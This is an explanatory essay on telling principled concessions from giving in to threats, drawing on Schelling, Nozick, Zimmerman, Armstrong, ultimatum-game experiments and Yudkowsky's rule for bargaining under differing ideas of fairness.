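# Telling a principled concession in bargaining from giving in to a threat

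## Offers, threats and concessions: the basic ideas

People bargain when each of them would rather agree than not, but they want different terms. Eventually someone gives way, which can mean settling on reasonable terms or rewarding someone for threatening harm. Economists, philosophers, lawyers and diplomats have all tried to say how the two differ. The distinction is hard to draw because in both cases the person who gives way ends up better off than if she had refused.

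A shopkeeper might pay a man $30 in either of two situations. In the first, he has an old ladder that is useless to him but worth $60 to her, and they settle on a price of $30. In the second, he is holding a brick and will leave her window alone for $30. The window would cost $100 to replace, and throwing the brick would cost him something too, say $10 for the risk of a fine. In both cases she is right to think that she is better off paying $30 than refusing. Yet almost everyone would call the first payment a purchase and the second extortion, and would say that she gave in only to the man with the brick.

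### Two places to measure from

The no-deal point is what each side gets if the talks fail and anyone who has made a threat carries it out. The no-interaction point is what each side would have had if the other had never made its demand or shaped its conduct to extract a concession. In the ladder example the two points are the same, because if the talks fail he takes the ladder home and she is left as if he had never called. They differ in the brick example, where the man himself creates the difference by carrying out his threat.

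Here are both cases, with the no-interaction point set at (0, 0). The man's result comes first in each pair and the shopkeeper's second.

| | No deal | Deal | Gain, measured from no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | (0, 0) | (+30, +30) | (+30, +30) |
| Brick | (−10, −100) | (+30, −30) | (+40, +70) |

The surplus is the total that the two sides gain by agreeing instead of failing to agree. It is $60 for the ladder and $110 for the brick. The shopkeeper is $30 better off if she buys the ladder and $70 better off if she pays the man with the brick. The higher figure in the last column does not make the brick the better bargain, because all of that $110 is damage avoided. The payment only moves $30 from her to him, whereas the sale puts a ladder where someone will use it.

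Baumann observes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since agreement leaves both parties better off than the worst case. In his example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, at a cost to herself of $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob pays, he is $9,000 better off than if she presses it, and Alice is $1,500 better off.

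Baumann thinks the similarity ends there. Someone who pays an extortionist gives other people a reason to threaten her, while someone who buys a ladder gives them a reason to offer her ladders. A person who expects offers therefore makes herself easy to find, and one who expects threats makes herself hard to find. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) had already noticed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a racketeer "cannot sell protection if he cannot find his customer at home". A shopkeeper who is out when the ladder seller calls misses a gain of $30, but she saves $30 if she is out when the extortionist calls and he gives up.

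This suggests defining an offer as a proposal to leave the other person better off than she would otherwise have been, in return for something, and extortion as a proposal to leave her worse off unless she pays. Both definitions depend on the baseline, the situation against which we judge whether a proposal improves or worsens her position. Baumann speaks of a "default option" and admits that the notion is vague. One reading he suggests is whatever a person would have done if he were just pursuing his own ends. On that reading, the brick man's default is to walk past, since throwing a brick costs him $10 and brings him nothing. Other defaults are much less obvious, as the case of a neighbour with loud music will show.

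### Threats, warnings and promises

The standard account of threats comes from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). On this account, a person makes a threat when he says that, if someone else acts in a certain way, he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do once she had acted. The man with the brick makes a threat in this sense, because he gains nothing by throwing it after the shopkeeper has refused. His only reason for saying he will throw it is that saying so may get him $30.

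Some things people call threats are therefore not threats in this sense. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police would want to call them anyway, so he is only passing on true information. Schelling proposes calling this a "warning". If the householder says he will shoot, he is making a threat. (Schelling's essay four years earlier used "threat" for both.) Similarly, the ladder man may tell the shopkeeper that he will sell to the shop next door if she will not meet his price. If he really would do that, he has warned her, and she can raise her bid without yielding to a threat.

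In this report, a threat is a declared intention to harm the other side unless it complies, when the harm would not be worth inflicting for any other reason. This is close to Schelling's sense of the word.

Schelling found it awkward to define a promise simply as a commitment that the other side welcomes, because many threats are useless without a promise attached. A government that wants spies to come forward, for example, must promise immunity to those who do as well as threaten to hunt down the rest. Likewise, the shopkeeper has much less reason to pay the brick man $30 if she suspects that he will break the window anyway or come back every Friday. Schelling concluded that "threat" and "promise" are best treated as names for two aspects of a single tactic, in which a person commits in advance to respond one way to compliance and another way to refusal.

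A promise burdens its maker when it works, because they then have to deliver, whereas a threat burdens its maker when it fails. Someone who promises more than necessary therefore wastes the difference, while someone who threatens more than necessary may lose nothing if the other side gives way.

However, he cannot be sure that she will pay. She may have misheard him or have nothing in the till, and then he must either carry out the threat or be seen to have bluffed. Schelling shows that this gives him a reason to keep the threat small. One way to do that is to leave it partly to chance. Suppose he would throw the brick with probability *p* if she refused. She would expect to lose 100*p* dollars by refusing and would lose 30 by paying, so paying is cheaper if *p* is above 0.3. In Schelling's general version, the target gains 1 by defying a threat that is not carried out and loses *X* by defying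 one that is, both compared with giving in. For giving in to be the better choice, *p* must exceed 1/(1 + *X*). For the shopkeeper, *X* is 70/30, which again gives 0.3.

### Why anyone believes a threat

If the man would rather not throw the brick once she has refused, she has reason to doubt that he will. Slantchev (2005), in *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, a set of lecture notes on international relations, calls this a dynamic commitment problem. Someone with this problem would benefit today from being bound to an action that he will not want to take when the time comes. Slantchev's example is the American threat during the Cold War to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The French doubted that the United States would accept a nuclear war for the sake of Paris, and they eventually built their own nuclear weapons.

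A threat or promise is credible when the other side has reason to believe that its maker will carry it out. The maker often supplies that reason through a commitment, a step that binds him to a later action he might otherwise not want to take. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer improves his bargaining position by giving up some of his own freedom. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

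Nobody in that story has threatened to damage anything, and if the talks fail, the seller still has her house. Commitment is therefore a wider idea than threat, and a hard bargainer may commit himself without being an extortionist. Schelling distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which fixes what a person will do, from a threat, which fixes how he will react to what somebody else does.

People who make threats can bind themselves to following through by staking their reputation on it, handing the decision to an agent who is paid for carrying out the threat, or putting themselves in a position where they can no longer stop. For example, a driver who is visibly going too fast to brake leaves it to the other driver to avoid the crash. Many people assume that a threat must hurt the target more than it hurts the person making it, but it need not. Schelling points out that a threat to ram an old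 car with a new one may succeed if the old car's owner believes it.

Anger can partly replace commitment in making a threat credible. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025), a draft paper in experimental economics, studies a game in which the first player either shares, which leaves $7 for her and $13 for the second player, or grabs. If she grabs, the second player can accept, which gives her $17 and him $3, or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. A second player who cares only about money will take the $3, so his threat to punish is empty. But if he expected her to share, her grab leaves him $10 short, and in the paper's model this frustration makes him want to hurt her. He punishes if the weight he puts on venting it exceeds 3/170, which is the $3 he gives up divided by the product of his $10 of frustration and the $17 he takes from her. A threat sent beforehand can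 make him willing to punish, because if she believes it, and he believes that she does, he now expects her to share and will be angrier if she grabs.

Dufwenberg and colleagues also ran the game in a laboratory. They report that when second players could send messages, their threats changed what people expected, made costly punishment more common and deterred first players from grabbing. The stakes were a few dollars, so the result may not hold for kidnappers or governments. Still, it is evidence against the common argument that a threat cannot be serious if carrying it out would leave the threatener poorer.

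### What "principled" means

In writing on negotiation, "principled" has a special sense that comes from Fisher and Ury's 1981 handbook, *Getting to Yes*. They advise bargainers to settle differences by objective criteria rather than a contest of wills, and in the preface to the second edition they describe this advice as practical, not moral. In the introduction, as LitCharts quotes it, they recommend that the result rest on "fair standards independent of the will of either side". For a ladder, such a standard might be the second-hand price of similar ladders. The shopkeeper yields to principle if she raises her bid from $30 to $35 because the seller shows her that similar ladders usually sell for $35, but to pressure if she raises it because he folds his arms and waits.

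The rule is to make principled concessions and never to give in to threats. The chapter on objective criteria in *Getting To Yes* treats threats as one form of pressure, along with bribes, manipulative appeals to trust and the simple refusal to budge. It recommends responding to all of them by inviting the other side to give its reasons and suggesting objective criteria. A principled negotiator can be moved by a good argument, so announcing that something is "a matter of principle" does not count as negotiating on principle. Katie Shonk suggests in her account of the method that when each side brings its own standard, they can look for the one in wider use, compromise between the two results, or let a neutral third party choose.

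This advice is sensible, but it does not distinguish the ladder case from the brick case, because a seller who refuses to budge is also applying pressure, even though he threatens only to leave. The advice does help us ask about the reasons for a concession. Here, a principled concession is one that a person makes for a reason that would hold without the threat, such as a fair standard or a valid claim. Capitulation is giving ground only because of a threat, in a way that rewards such threats. Suppose the man with the brick mended the shopkeeper's awning last month, and she never paid him the $30 they agreed on. She owes him that money regardless of the threat, so paying it is a principled concession. If the brick frightens her into paying $50, the extra $20 is capitulation.

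Someone who sees a woman hand money to a man with a brick cannot easily tell which reason moved her. Schelling describes a strategic use for principles that arises from this difficulty. A bargainer who retreats from demanding 60 per cent to 50 can make a stand there, because an even split is a conspicuous place to stop. If he retreats to 49, the other side will expect him to keep retreating. A principle can mark a stopping place, as can a precedent, a round number or a river on a map. Schelling therefore says that a bargainer who has decided to give way needs an excuse, and that a shrewd opponent who wants the concession will help him find one. This makes a stated principle rather weak evidence that a concession was principled, since someone who has simply lost his nerve has every reason to offer one too.

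### Four proposed criteria

Attempts to distinguish principled concessions from giving in to threats have used four criteria, alone or in combination. Under the baseline criterion, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she would have been in some suitable baseline, such as the no-interaction point. The fairness criterion concerns the demand itself, so a concession made to reach a fair division is principled however hard the other side pushed. Experiments with the ultimatum game have made the idea of a fair division more precise. Under the precedent criterion, a bargainer should apply a policy test by considering whether she would do better or worse if everyone knew in advance that she refused proposals of this kind. Under the credibility criterion, she has grounds to give way only if the other side would actually carry out its threat.

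## Paying a neighbour to turn down loud music

A tenant cannot sleep because her neighbour is playing loud music. She knocks on his door, and he says he will turn it down for $10. He might be a music lover, who enjoys his music loud and wants something in return for giving that up. Or he might be a profiteer, who does not care for the music and plays it only because he has found that people will pay him to stop. Most people would say that the music lover is proposing a trade and the profiteer is extorting money.

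Suppose an evening of noise is as bad for the tenant as losing $25. The music lover gets $6 of pleasure from it, while the profiteer would rather read and finds it a $2 nuisance. Each pair of results lists the neighbour's first.

| | She refuses (no-deal point) | She pays | No-interaction point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music lover | (+6, −25) | (+10, −10) | (+6, −25) |
| Profiteer | (−2, −25) | (+10, −10) | (0, 0) |

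The tenant loses $10 if she pays either man and $25 if she refuses. Her results differ only in the last column. If nobody had thought of charging her, the music lover would still have played his records, but the profiteer would have left the stereo off. So she can be glad that the music lover is open to offers, but she has reason to wish that the profiteer had never had the idea.

Hardin's *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* explains that "blackmail" once meant the tribute that English people living near the Scottish border paid to Scottish chieftains for immunity from raids. The word covered payment for protection from other marauders and for protection from the chieftain's own raids. Hardin regards the first as an ordinary exchange of services, in contrast to the second.

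All this depends on the no-interaction point being the right baseline, and philosophers who write about coercion have argued for decades about whether it is.

### Nozick's two baselines

Most of that argument goes back to Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick held roughly that one person coerces another when he sets out to keep her from doing something and credibly tells her that he will make it less attractive, and she refrains partly for that reason. But someone who offers a reward also makes one choice less attractive than another, so Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing the proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

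In practice, we call a proposal a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline. By this standard, the man with the brick was making a threat, because people do not normally break shop windows, and the man with the ladder was making an offer.

An evening of noise is the outcome the tenant likes less. If the music lover has always played his records at night, she expects noise and he is making an offer. The profiteer is making a threat the first time he tries this, because she expects quiet. But if he has done it every night for a year, she expects noise from him too, and by this standard he is now making an offer. It would be strange if repeating a threat were enough to turn it into an offer.

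Nozick illustrated the difficulty with the case of a slave-owner who beats his slave every day, for no reason connected with anything the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is that nobody beats the slave at all. When these baselines differ, Nozick proposed using the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the owner is threatening him.

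The baseline a person prefers can differ from the moral one. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) discusses another of Nozick's examples, in which a supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands that he also perform an unpleasant task. We may suppose that the supplier morally should not be selling the drug, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so Nozick counts the new terms as a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on the essay, questions this, because a shop that raises the price of bread may be making a bad offer but is surely not threatening anyone.

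Nozick's solution does not distinguish the music lover from the profiteer. If the tenant has a right to quiet evenings, the moral baseline is silence, which she prefers, so both neighbours are threatening her, however long the profiteer has been playing. If people may play what they like at home, a profiteer who has played for a long time is again making offers. We could add that it is wrong to make noise in order to charge for stopping, but that is very nearly the judgement we were trying to explain.

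### Does a moral baseline assume too much?

Zimmerman thinks that a moral baseline makes it pointless to ask whether someone is being coerced. He has in mind the old dispute over whether an employer coerces a worker who must either take a bad job or starve. Both sides cared about the answer because they thought coercion would count against capitalism. If we must first decide whether employers are acting within their rights, we settle the argument about capitalism before we reach the question of coercion. Likewise, a tenant whose lease guarantees quiet after ten can point to the lease without arguing about coercion.

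The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we can sometimes see that a person is coercing someone without knowing whether he is wrong to do it. A moral baseline also makes the same method coercive when some people use it and not when others do. The mafia coerces a shopkeeper when it threatens to destroy her property unless she pays for protection, but a just state arguably does not when it threatens to confiscate her property unless she pays her taxes.

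Those who favour a moral baseline can reply that rights are often clear enough to use. Alan Wertheimer, the best known of them, relies on the reasoning of American courts. Michael Gorr's alternative, which lets the recipient's preferences settle everything, has worse consequences. The encyclopedia's objection is that people would like free electricity, so an electricity company would seem to coerce its customers whenever it threatened to cut off anyone who did not pay.

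Zimmerman's own solution needs no moral baseline. He accepts that the slave-owner is making an offer, but says an offer is coercive if the recipient would much rather have started from some other feasible situation and the person making the offer actively keeps him out of it. Suppose a factory owner kidnaps a man and leaves him on the beach of an island where all the jobs are terrible. The next day he offers the man one of them as an alternative to starving. The owner of the only other factory on the island makes him the same offer. Zimmerman says both exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him.

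This explains what is wrong with the profiteer even after a year, since he is the one who deprives the tenant of a quiet evening. But the music lover deprives her of it too, so we need something else to distinguish them. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who each charge a suspect with trafficking in heroin and later offer to let him plead guilty to possession. The first believes he can prove trafficking, and realises only after bringing the charge that a plea bargain would get him evidence against the accomplices. The second knows that his case is weak and brings the charge to scare the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman's intuition is that only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, and he concludes that intention matters in at least some cases. The first prosecutor would have brought the charge anyway, just as the music lover would have played his records.

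In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Scott Anderson distinguishes accounts that explain coercion by how the target's situation changes from accounts that focus on the coercer. The first kind typically needs a baseline for that change. It is hard to apply to the neighbours because they differ mainly in why they play the music.

Intention may not be enough, though. An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's article put two further cases to him. In one, a thief steals a car that a man needs to earn his living, then offers to return it if the man does a disagreeable job. In the other, the man had stolen the car himself, and its owner finds it years later, takes it back and makes him the same offer. The only important difference is who has a right to the car. Zimmerman admits he is unsure whether the owner's offer is coercive, and says we may have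 to give up some intuitions for the sake of a good theory. But it is hard to believe that ownership makes no difference.

### Armstrong's default point

Another baseline is what would have happened if nobody had made the proposal. *Coercive Offers* attributes this approach to Steiner (1975). Under his scheme, a proposal is an offer if accepting it is better than that baseline and refusing it is no worse, and a threat if accepting and refusing are both worse. The article rejects the scheme because an offer can be so poor that its recipient does better to refuse. With the figures above, the scheme classes the music lover's proposal as an offer and the profiteer's as a threat. But if the profiteer has already started the music when he names his price, the tenant would have had to listen to it even without the proposal. To class the proposal as a threat, we have to set the baseline before he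 put the record on, as the no-interaction point does.

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician by training, calls this starting point the default and argues that very little else distinguishes extortion from trade. In *Extortion and trade negotiations* he describes a game in which one player can leave the default alone or make a threat. The other player then surrenders or resists, and if she resists, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat. Armstrong counts walking away from a deal as a threat too, so he needs further conditions to pick out extortion:

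- The threatener likes surrender best, and the victim likes it less than the default.
- The threatener would rather not carry out the threat, and would prefer the default to doing so.
- The victim is worse off than in the default if he does carry it out.

The profiteer meets all of these conditions. His default is silence, so if the tenant surrenders, he gains $10 and she loses $10. Carrying out the threat would cost him $2 and her $25. The music lover doesn't meet all of them, because he would play music anyway. Paying him therefore leaves the tenant $15 better off, and he enjoys carrying out his "threat".

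None of the conditions requires the demand to be unfair. Armstrong says that a person can extort fair treatment, and that many of the civil rights movement's boycotts would count as extortion on some views of the default.

People therefore have a reason to argue about the default or disguise it. A negotiator may say that he personally wants peace but needs a concession to calm his unpredictable president, which presents the harm as something that will happen anyway. The profiteer can do the same by claiming to love the music.

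Sometimes even an honest person could not say what the default is. Armstrong gives the example of a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells the pictures to them for a large sum, which is plainly blackmail. But perhaps the couple just happened to be in the background of another picture, and he is charging them to suppress it. Perhaps he spends his time where such couples meet because the extra money is welcome. Or he may never have thought about it, but only photographers who work in such places earn enough to stay in business. This last possibility is awkward for any account based on intention, because the photographer has no plan to exploit anyone, yet he is there because couples pay.

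Armstrong concludes that social norms largely determine defaults, and that having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust to it. This partly answers Zimmerman. If a building has a rule of quiet after ten, both neighbours are charging the tenant for obeying the rule if they ask for money at eleven. At nine, the music lover is asking to be paid for giving up music he is entitled to play. The rule can distinguish these cases even if the cutoff could just as well have been half past ten.

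### The policy test

We can also compare the neighbours without first agreeing on a default. Suppose everyone knows in advance that the tenant never pays for quiet. The music lover plays his records because he enjoys them, and she loses $25. She would have lost only $10 if he had known her as someone who pays, so her reputation for not paying costs her $15. The profiteer dislikes the noise and expects no money, so he leaves the stereo off. She loses nothing, whereas she would lose $10 if she were known to pay.

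Under the policy test, a proposal is extortion if its target would do better by being known to refuse such proposals, and a trade if she would do worse. The answer does not depend on how long the profiteer has been making noise or on whether the tenant has a right to quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that if the law readily excuses people who give in to threats, threats may become more worthwhile, whereas excuses have no effect on natural dangers such as bad weather.

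Her reputation for refusing to pay can deter the profiteer only if it exists before the music starts. If the profiteer is already playing and has never heard of her policy, refusing tonight may just mean an evening of noise, and any benefit comes later.

She also has to know which kind of neighbour she has. Suppose she cannot tell, and a share *q* of her possible neighbours are profiteers. If she is known to pay, she loses $10 whoever moves in. If she is known to refuse, she loses $25 to a music lover and nothing to a profiteer, or an average of $25(1 − *q*). Refusing is the better policy if *q* is above 0.6. A reputation for paying also raises *q* by attracting profiteers. A music lover may also learn to turn the volume up beyond what he likes before she knocks. She can sensibly pay him to go below the volume he would choose for himself, but paying him to return to that volume rewards him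 for exceeding it.

### The lender and the seller of food

A lender tells a borrower who has fallen behind that he will repossess her house unless she pays. Nozick's baselines handle this easily if lenders normally repossess in such cases and are entitled to. The policy test has more trouble with it. If selling the house would bring in more than repossession costs, the lender will take it even from a borrower known to refuse such demands, so she does better to pay. But if the house is nearly worthless and the legal fees are high, he would threaten repossession only to frighten her, and a borrower known to ignore such threats might keep her house. The test would then class him as an extortionist, even though paying a valid debt is a principled concession.

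The verdict changes if we judge from the time the borrower applies for the mortgage. Someone known never to pay under pressure would have trouble getting one, so her reputation could keep her from buying a house. Judged from then, the lender's power to repossess is part of a trade. This earlier date seems the better one to use, because the borrower accepted the risk of repossession to get the loan, but that reason rests on her consent, which is not part of the policy test.

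Irish borrowers gained something like the power to refuse safely on 25 July 2011, when Justice Dunne ruled in *Start Mortgages v Gunn* that a 2009 Act had failed to preserve the terms of older legislation on transferring property rights. The ruling effectively stopped banks from repossessing houses after a default in most cases. O'Malley (2018), in *Did the Dunne Judgement Lead to More Mortgage Defaults*, notes that economic theory predicts more defaults after such a ruling, and that policymakers have to weigh this moral hazard against the benefit of fewer repossessions. People who already had mortgages stood to gain, but those still hoping for one had reason to worry about how lenders would respond.

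The test can even count self-defence as extortion. A woman who would kick and shout if anyone grabbed her bag is in effect proposing to every thief that he leave it alone. A thief would do better if she knew that he would take it whatever she did, since she would then have less reason to fight. We can fairly object that the bag is hers, but that objection relies on the rights we had hoped to do without.

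Suppose a man with grain to spare offers a starving family some of it in exchange for everything they own. If he expected them to refuse, he would sell the grain to someone else and they would starve, so by the policy test he is proposing a trade. Many people would call this a threat, because their moral baseline is that he ought to let the family have the grain cheaply or for nothing.

Zimmerman would probably call charging a very high price in a shortage exploitation, not coercion, provided that the seller did not cause the shortage. He imagines two men who charge an outrageous price for penicillin, one after quietly cornering the market and the other after an accident has destroyed everyone else's stock. He is inclined to say that only the first man coerces his customers. The policy test gives the same result, because cornering the market would be pointless if the man expected customers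 to refuse. Joan McGregor, whose account the encyclopedia also describes, does not think it matters how the weaker party became weak. In her view, a seller coerces someone by taking advantage of them when they depend on him, he can influence their fate, and they face a serious evil such as starvation.

It is also unclear which proposals count as the same kind. If nobody else wants the grain, a family known to refuse any price above $5 might get it for $5. But every buyer would like to be known for refusing all but the lowest price. If wanting that reputation were enough for extortion, anyone who asked for more than his minimum would be an extortionist. To avoid this, we have to apply the test to the choice between dealing and not dealing, and then it doesn't settle the price. In Armstrong's example, two people trading water for food will both die if they cannot agree. Each is better off dealing,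 but that does not determine how much water the food is worth. Armstrong also asks whether an outcome that neither of them would ever allow can serve as a default.

### Extortion, brinkmanship and onlookers

Suppose the profiteer has twenty neighbours instead of one, and each will pay him $10 if she believes he will otherwise keep her awake. One is known never to pay. He has a good reason to play music through her wall, because it costs him $2 and may bring in $190 from the other nineteen. Armstrong makes this argument in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, and adds that an extortionist might want one target to resist so that he can make an example of her.

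This is a serious problem for the policy test. The tenant who refuses now loses $25 instead of $10, so under the test she has turned down a trade. We can avoid that result by asking what would happen if all twenty tenants were known to refuse, since the profiteer would then have nobody to influence, but no tenant can bring that about alone.

Armstrong contrasts extortion with what he calls brinkmanship, in which someone demands better terms and says he will otherwise wreck a deal that would benefit both sides. He warns that neither term quite matches ordinary use. The music lover would be better off accepting anything above $6, so he engages in brinkmanship if he demands $24 and says he will otherwise play all night. Brinkmanship is usually harder to sustain when others are watching. If a businessman has twenty possible partners and ruins a deal with one of them, the others will offer him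 fewer and worse deals. Someone who rejects unfair terms can therefore be more confident that the person demanding them will not gain by refusing to compromise.

The outcome depends on how many parties can make threats and how many can receive them:

| Threateners | Targets | Extortion | Brinkmanship |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | No clear best policy | Essentially the same as extortion |
| One | Many | Effective and hard to resist | Ineffective |
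| Many | One | The target has strong reason to resist | Even less effective |
| Many | Many | Hard to predict, with several stable patterns | Ineffective |

Armstrong uses the Cold War superpowers to illustrate one threatener facing one target, and a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists to illustrate many threateners facing one target. He expects brinkmanship to work better where people disagree about what is fair, because onlookers may not think the demand is excessive.

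Several readers could not tell extortion from brinkmanship. One wrote that their payoffs looked identical and that the argument would fail without a clear distinction. The discussion turned to a dominant retailer that buys only from suppliers who cut their prices to the minimum. This looks like brinkmanship, since the retailer only refuses to buy, but a small supplier with no other customer may go out of business. The reply was that this is closer to extortion, because brinkmanship fails only when people can take their business elsewhere. By that reasoning, the music lover who demands $24 may also be closer to extortion, since his neighbours cannot easily move. The same refusal to deal can then change category when a competitor opens nearby.

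Another contributor proposed a more exact test, under which a demand is extortion if it would be worth making even to someone certain to refuse, so that the threatener would have to carry out his threat at a loss. This conflicts with the policy test in the simplest case, where a profiteer has only one neighbour and she is known never to pay. He gains nothing by playing music, so he leaves her in peace, which makes his demand extortion by the policy test. By the proposed test, it is not extortion until other tenants are there to hear the music. The policy test is closer to what most people mean by the word, but the proposed test identifies the threats that one person's reputation for refusing cannot prevent.

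## Refusing an unfair split in the ultimatum game

The policy test can help a tenant decide whether to deal with her neighbour, but it does not settle the price. The ultimatum game, a standard economics experiment, is only about the price. An experimenter gives two strangers $10 to divide. One, the proposer, offers a share to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. They play only once and cannot haggle.

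Some ordinary negotiations come down to the same choice. In an example from the reference website Arbital's article *Ultimatum Game*, the only used car for sale in a town is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer. The surplus is $3,000, and any price in between leaves both better off. If the buyer refuses to go above $5,300, the seller can have a tenth of the surplus or none of it, like a responder choosing between $1 and nothing.

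Suppose both players care only about money and the proposer has to offer a whole number of dollars, at least one. If he offers $1, the responder does better to take it. The proposer can predict this, so he offers $1 and keeps $9. Game theorists call this the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing plans at any stage of the game, including stages they never reach. If she planned to reject anything under $5 and he planned to offer $5, neither could gain by changing plans alone. But theorists rule out this pair of plans because hers is not credible. If he did offer $1, she would lose money by sticking to it.

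Real responders often turn money down. In one set of results that Arbital reports, they accepted 96 per cent of $5 offers, 79 per cent of $4 offers, 45 per cent of $3 offers, 27 per cent of $2 offers and 20 per cent of $1 offers. A proposer facing these people would make $4.80 on average by offering half and only $1.80 by trying to keep $9, so even a greedy proposer should offer half. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes two groups of responders in which nobody accepted an offer of zero. In one of the groups, made up of Kenyan farmers, almost half rejected an offer of 30 per cent.

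Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, conclude that people either enjoy rejecting unfair offers or dislike accepting them. They used pooled results from eleven papers to test another explanation, that these people want as much money as they can get but make mistakes, and turning down $1 by mistake costs them little. In the model they tested, a selfish but error-prone responder accepts any positive offer more often than not, and accepts zero half the time because it makes no difference to her. The real responders accepted zero less than half the time, and they rejected a range of low offers more often than they accepted them. Akdeniz and van Veelen left out the games with the largest stakes, since researchers disagree about whether the amount of money matters.

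They also argue that such a taste could not have evolved unless rejecting offers brought some benefit. In one of their models it does, because proposers can sometimes find out how little a person will accept, and people who accept less receive less. This is much the same reasoning as the policy test. It is harder to apply in a laboratory, where the proposer is an anonymous stranger who cannot find this out, so a responder who rejects $2 just loses $2. Arbital suggests that people may have a good general sense of whom they are likely to face, or may act by instinct as if others could predict them.

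Responders also care about what the proposer could have done. They are far more likely to accept $2 if the rules prevent him from offering more. Proposers may offer more because they fear rejection. *How does AI Distribute the pie* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) finds that the risk of rejection explains seemingly altruistic offers by language models.

### Is it a threat to refuse?

Suppose the proposer is about to offer $2 when the responder tells him she will reject anything under $5. If he offers $2 anyway and she rejects it, she loses $2 and he loses $8. Her only reason to do this is to get a better offer, so her announcement is a threat as we have defined it. If people should never give in to threats, he should ignore her. But many people who believe that would also say she is right to hold out for half.

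The policy test does not help here, because it counts both her announcement and his $2 offer as extortion. He would do better if responders knew that he ignored such announcements, and she would do better if proposers knew that she never accepted $2. His ability to predict her does not help either. Arbital describes a proposer who follows the subgame-perfect reasoning but can foresee how the responder will answer every offer. He offers her $5 if he foresees that she will reject anything less, but for the same reason he offers her $9 if he foresees that she will reject anything under $9.

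One possible solution is to give special status to a default action. Nobody owns the $10 until both players agree, so a player who refuses only leaves things as they were. This distinguishes the responder from the man with the brick, who damages something the shopkeeper already has. But it also excuses a responder who demands $9 and a proposer who insists on keeping $9, since each is only declining to agree. There is also more than one possible default. A responder who was just pursuing her own ends would take $2 over nothing, so on Baumann's reading she departs from the default by rejecting the $2.

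Another answer is that fairness makes the difference. A responder who holds out for $5 is refusing to let the proposer exploit her, while one who holds out for $9 is trying to exploit him. This gives the verdict most people want when two strangers divide a windfall. It helps less with the car, where the seller may say she needs the money more and the buyer may say he has driven forty miles to see it. It also doesn't show that the responder's demand isn't a threat, since people can use threats to get fair treatment, as Armstrong points out about boycotts.

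We could also accept that refusing is a threat and say that some threats are acceptable. That would end the argument over whether to call it a threat, but we would still need to decide which threats are acceptable, and fairness is the obvious way to choose.

I think these answers fit together better once we separate what the responder does from what the proposer does in reply.

Her announcement is a threat, but he may still be making a principled concession if he raises his offer to $5, because an even split is a reasonable way to divide a windfall whether or not she threatens him. If he raises it to $9, he has no such reason for the extra $4 and is giving in to her threat by offering it.

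### When people disagree about what is fair

Two people who both mean to be fair may still disagree about what is fair. If each refuses anything less than what they consider a fair share, they may end up with nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a rule for this situation in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*.

His example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They play four rounds, and each can read the other's computer code and so predict what the other will do. In each round, both score 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Over the four rounds, each player scores 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

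Suppose he will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if she cooperates in all four. She would score 9 and he would score 14. This is better for her than 8, but Yudkowsky thinks she should obviously refuse. Anyone who could see that she would accept (9, 14) would offer her that instead of (12, 12).

His rule is that she may accept less than her fair result only if the other player also gets less than he would at the fair result. Suppose he sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair, while she believes that (12, 12) is. The rule sorts the possible outcomes like this:

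| Her score, his score | Compared with her fair point of (12, 12) | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| (11, 13) | She loses 1 and he gains 1 | Refuse |
| (9, 14) | She loses 3 and he gains 2 | Refuse |
| (10, 11) | She loses 2 and he loses 1 | May accept |
| (8, 8) | Both lose 4 | No deal |

He can accept (10, 11) by the same rule, because each of them gets less than at his fair point of (11, 13). Their scores add up to 21, which is 3 less than if they had agreed on what was fair but 5 more than if the talks had failed. He has not profited from his view of fairness, since he would have scored 12 if he had shared hers.

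To reach such a deal, each player can list outcomes that start at the fair point and get steadily worse for both. Yudkowsky's example runs (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The players should be able to agree on an outcome unless one player's idea of fairness is very skewed. He adds that a player might end the list well before the no-deal point if the outcomes become too lopsided.

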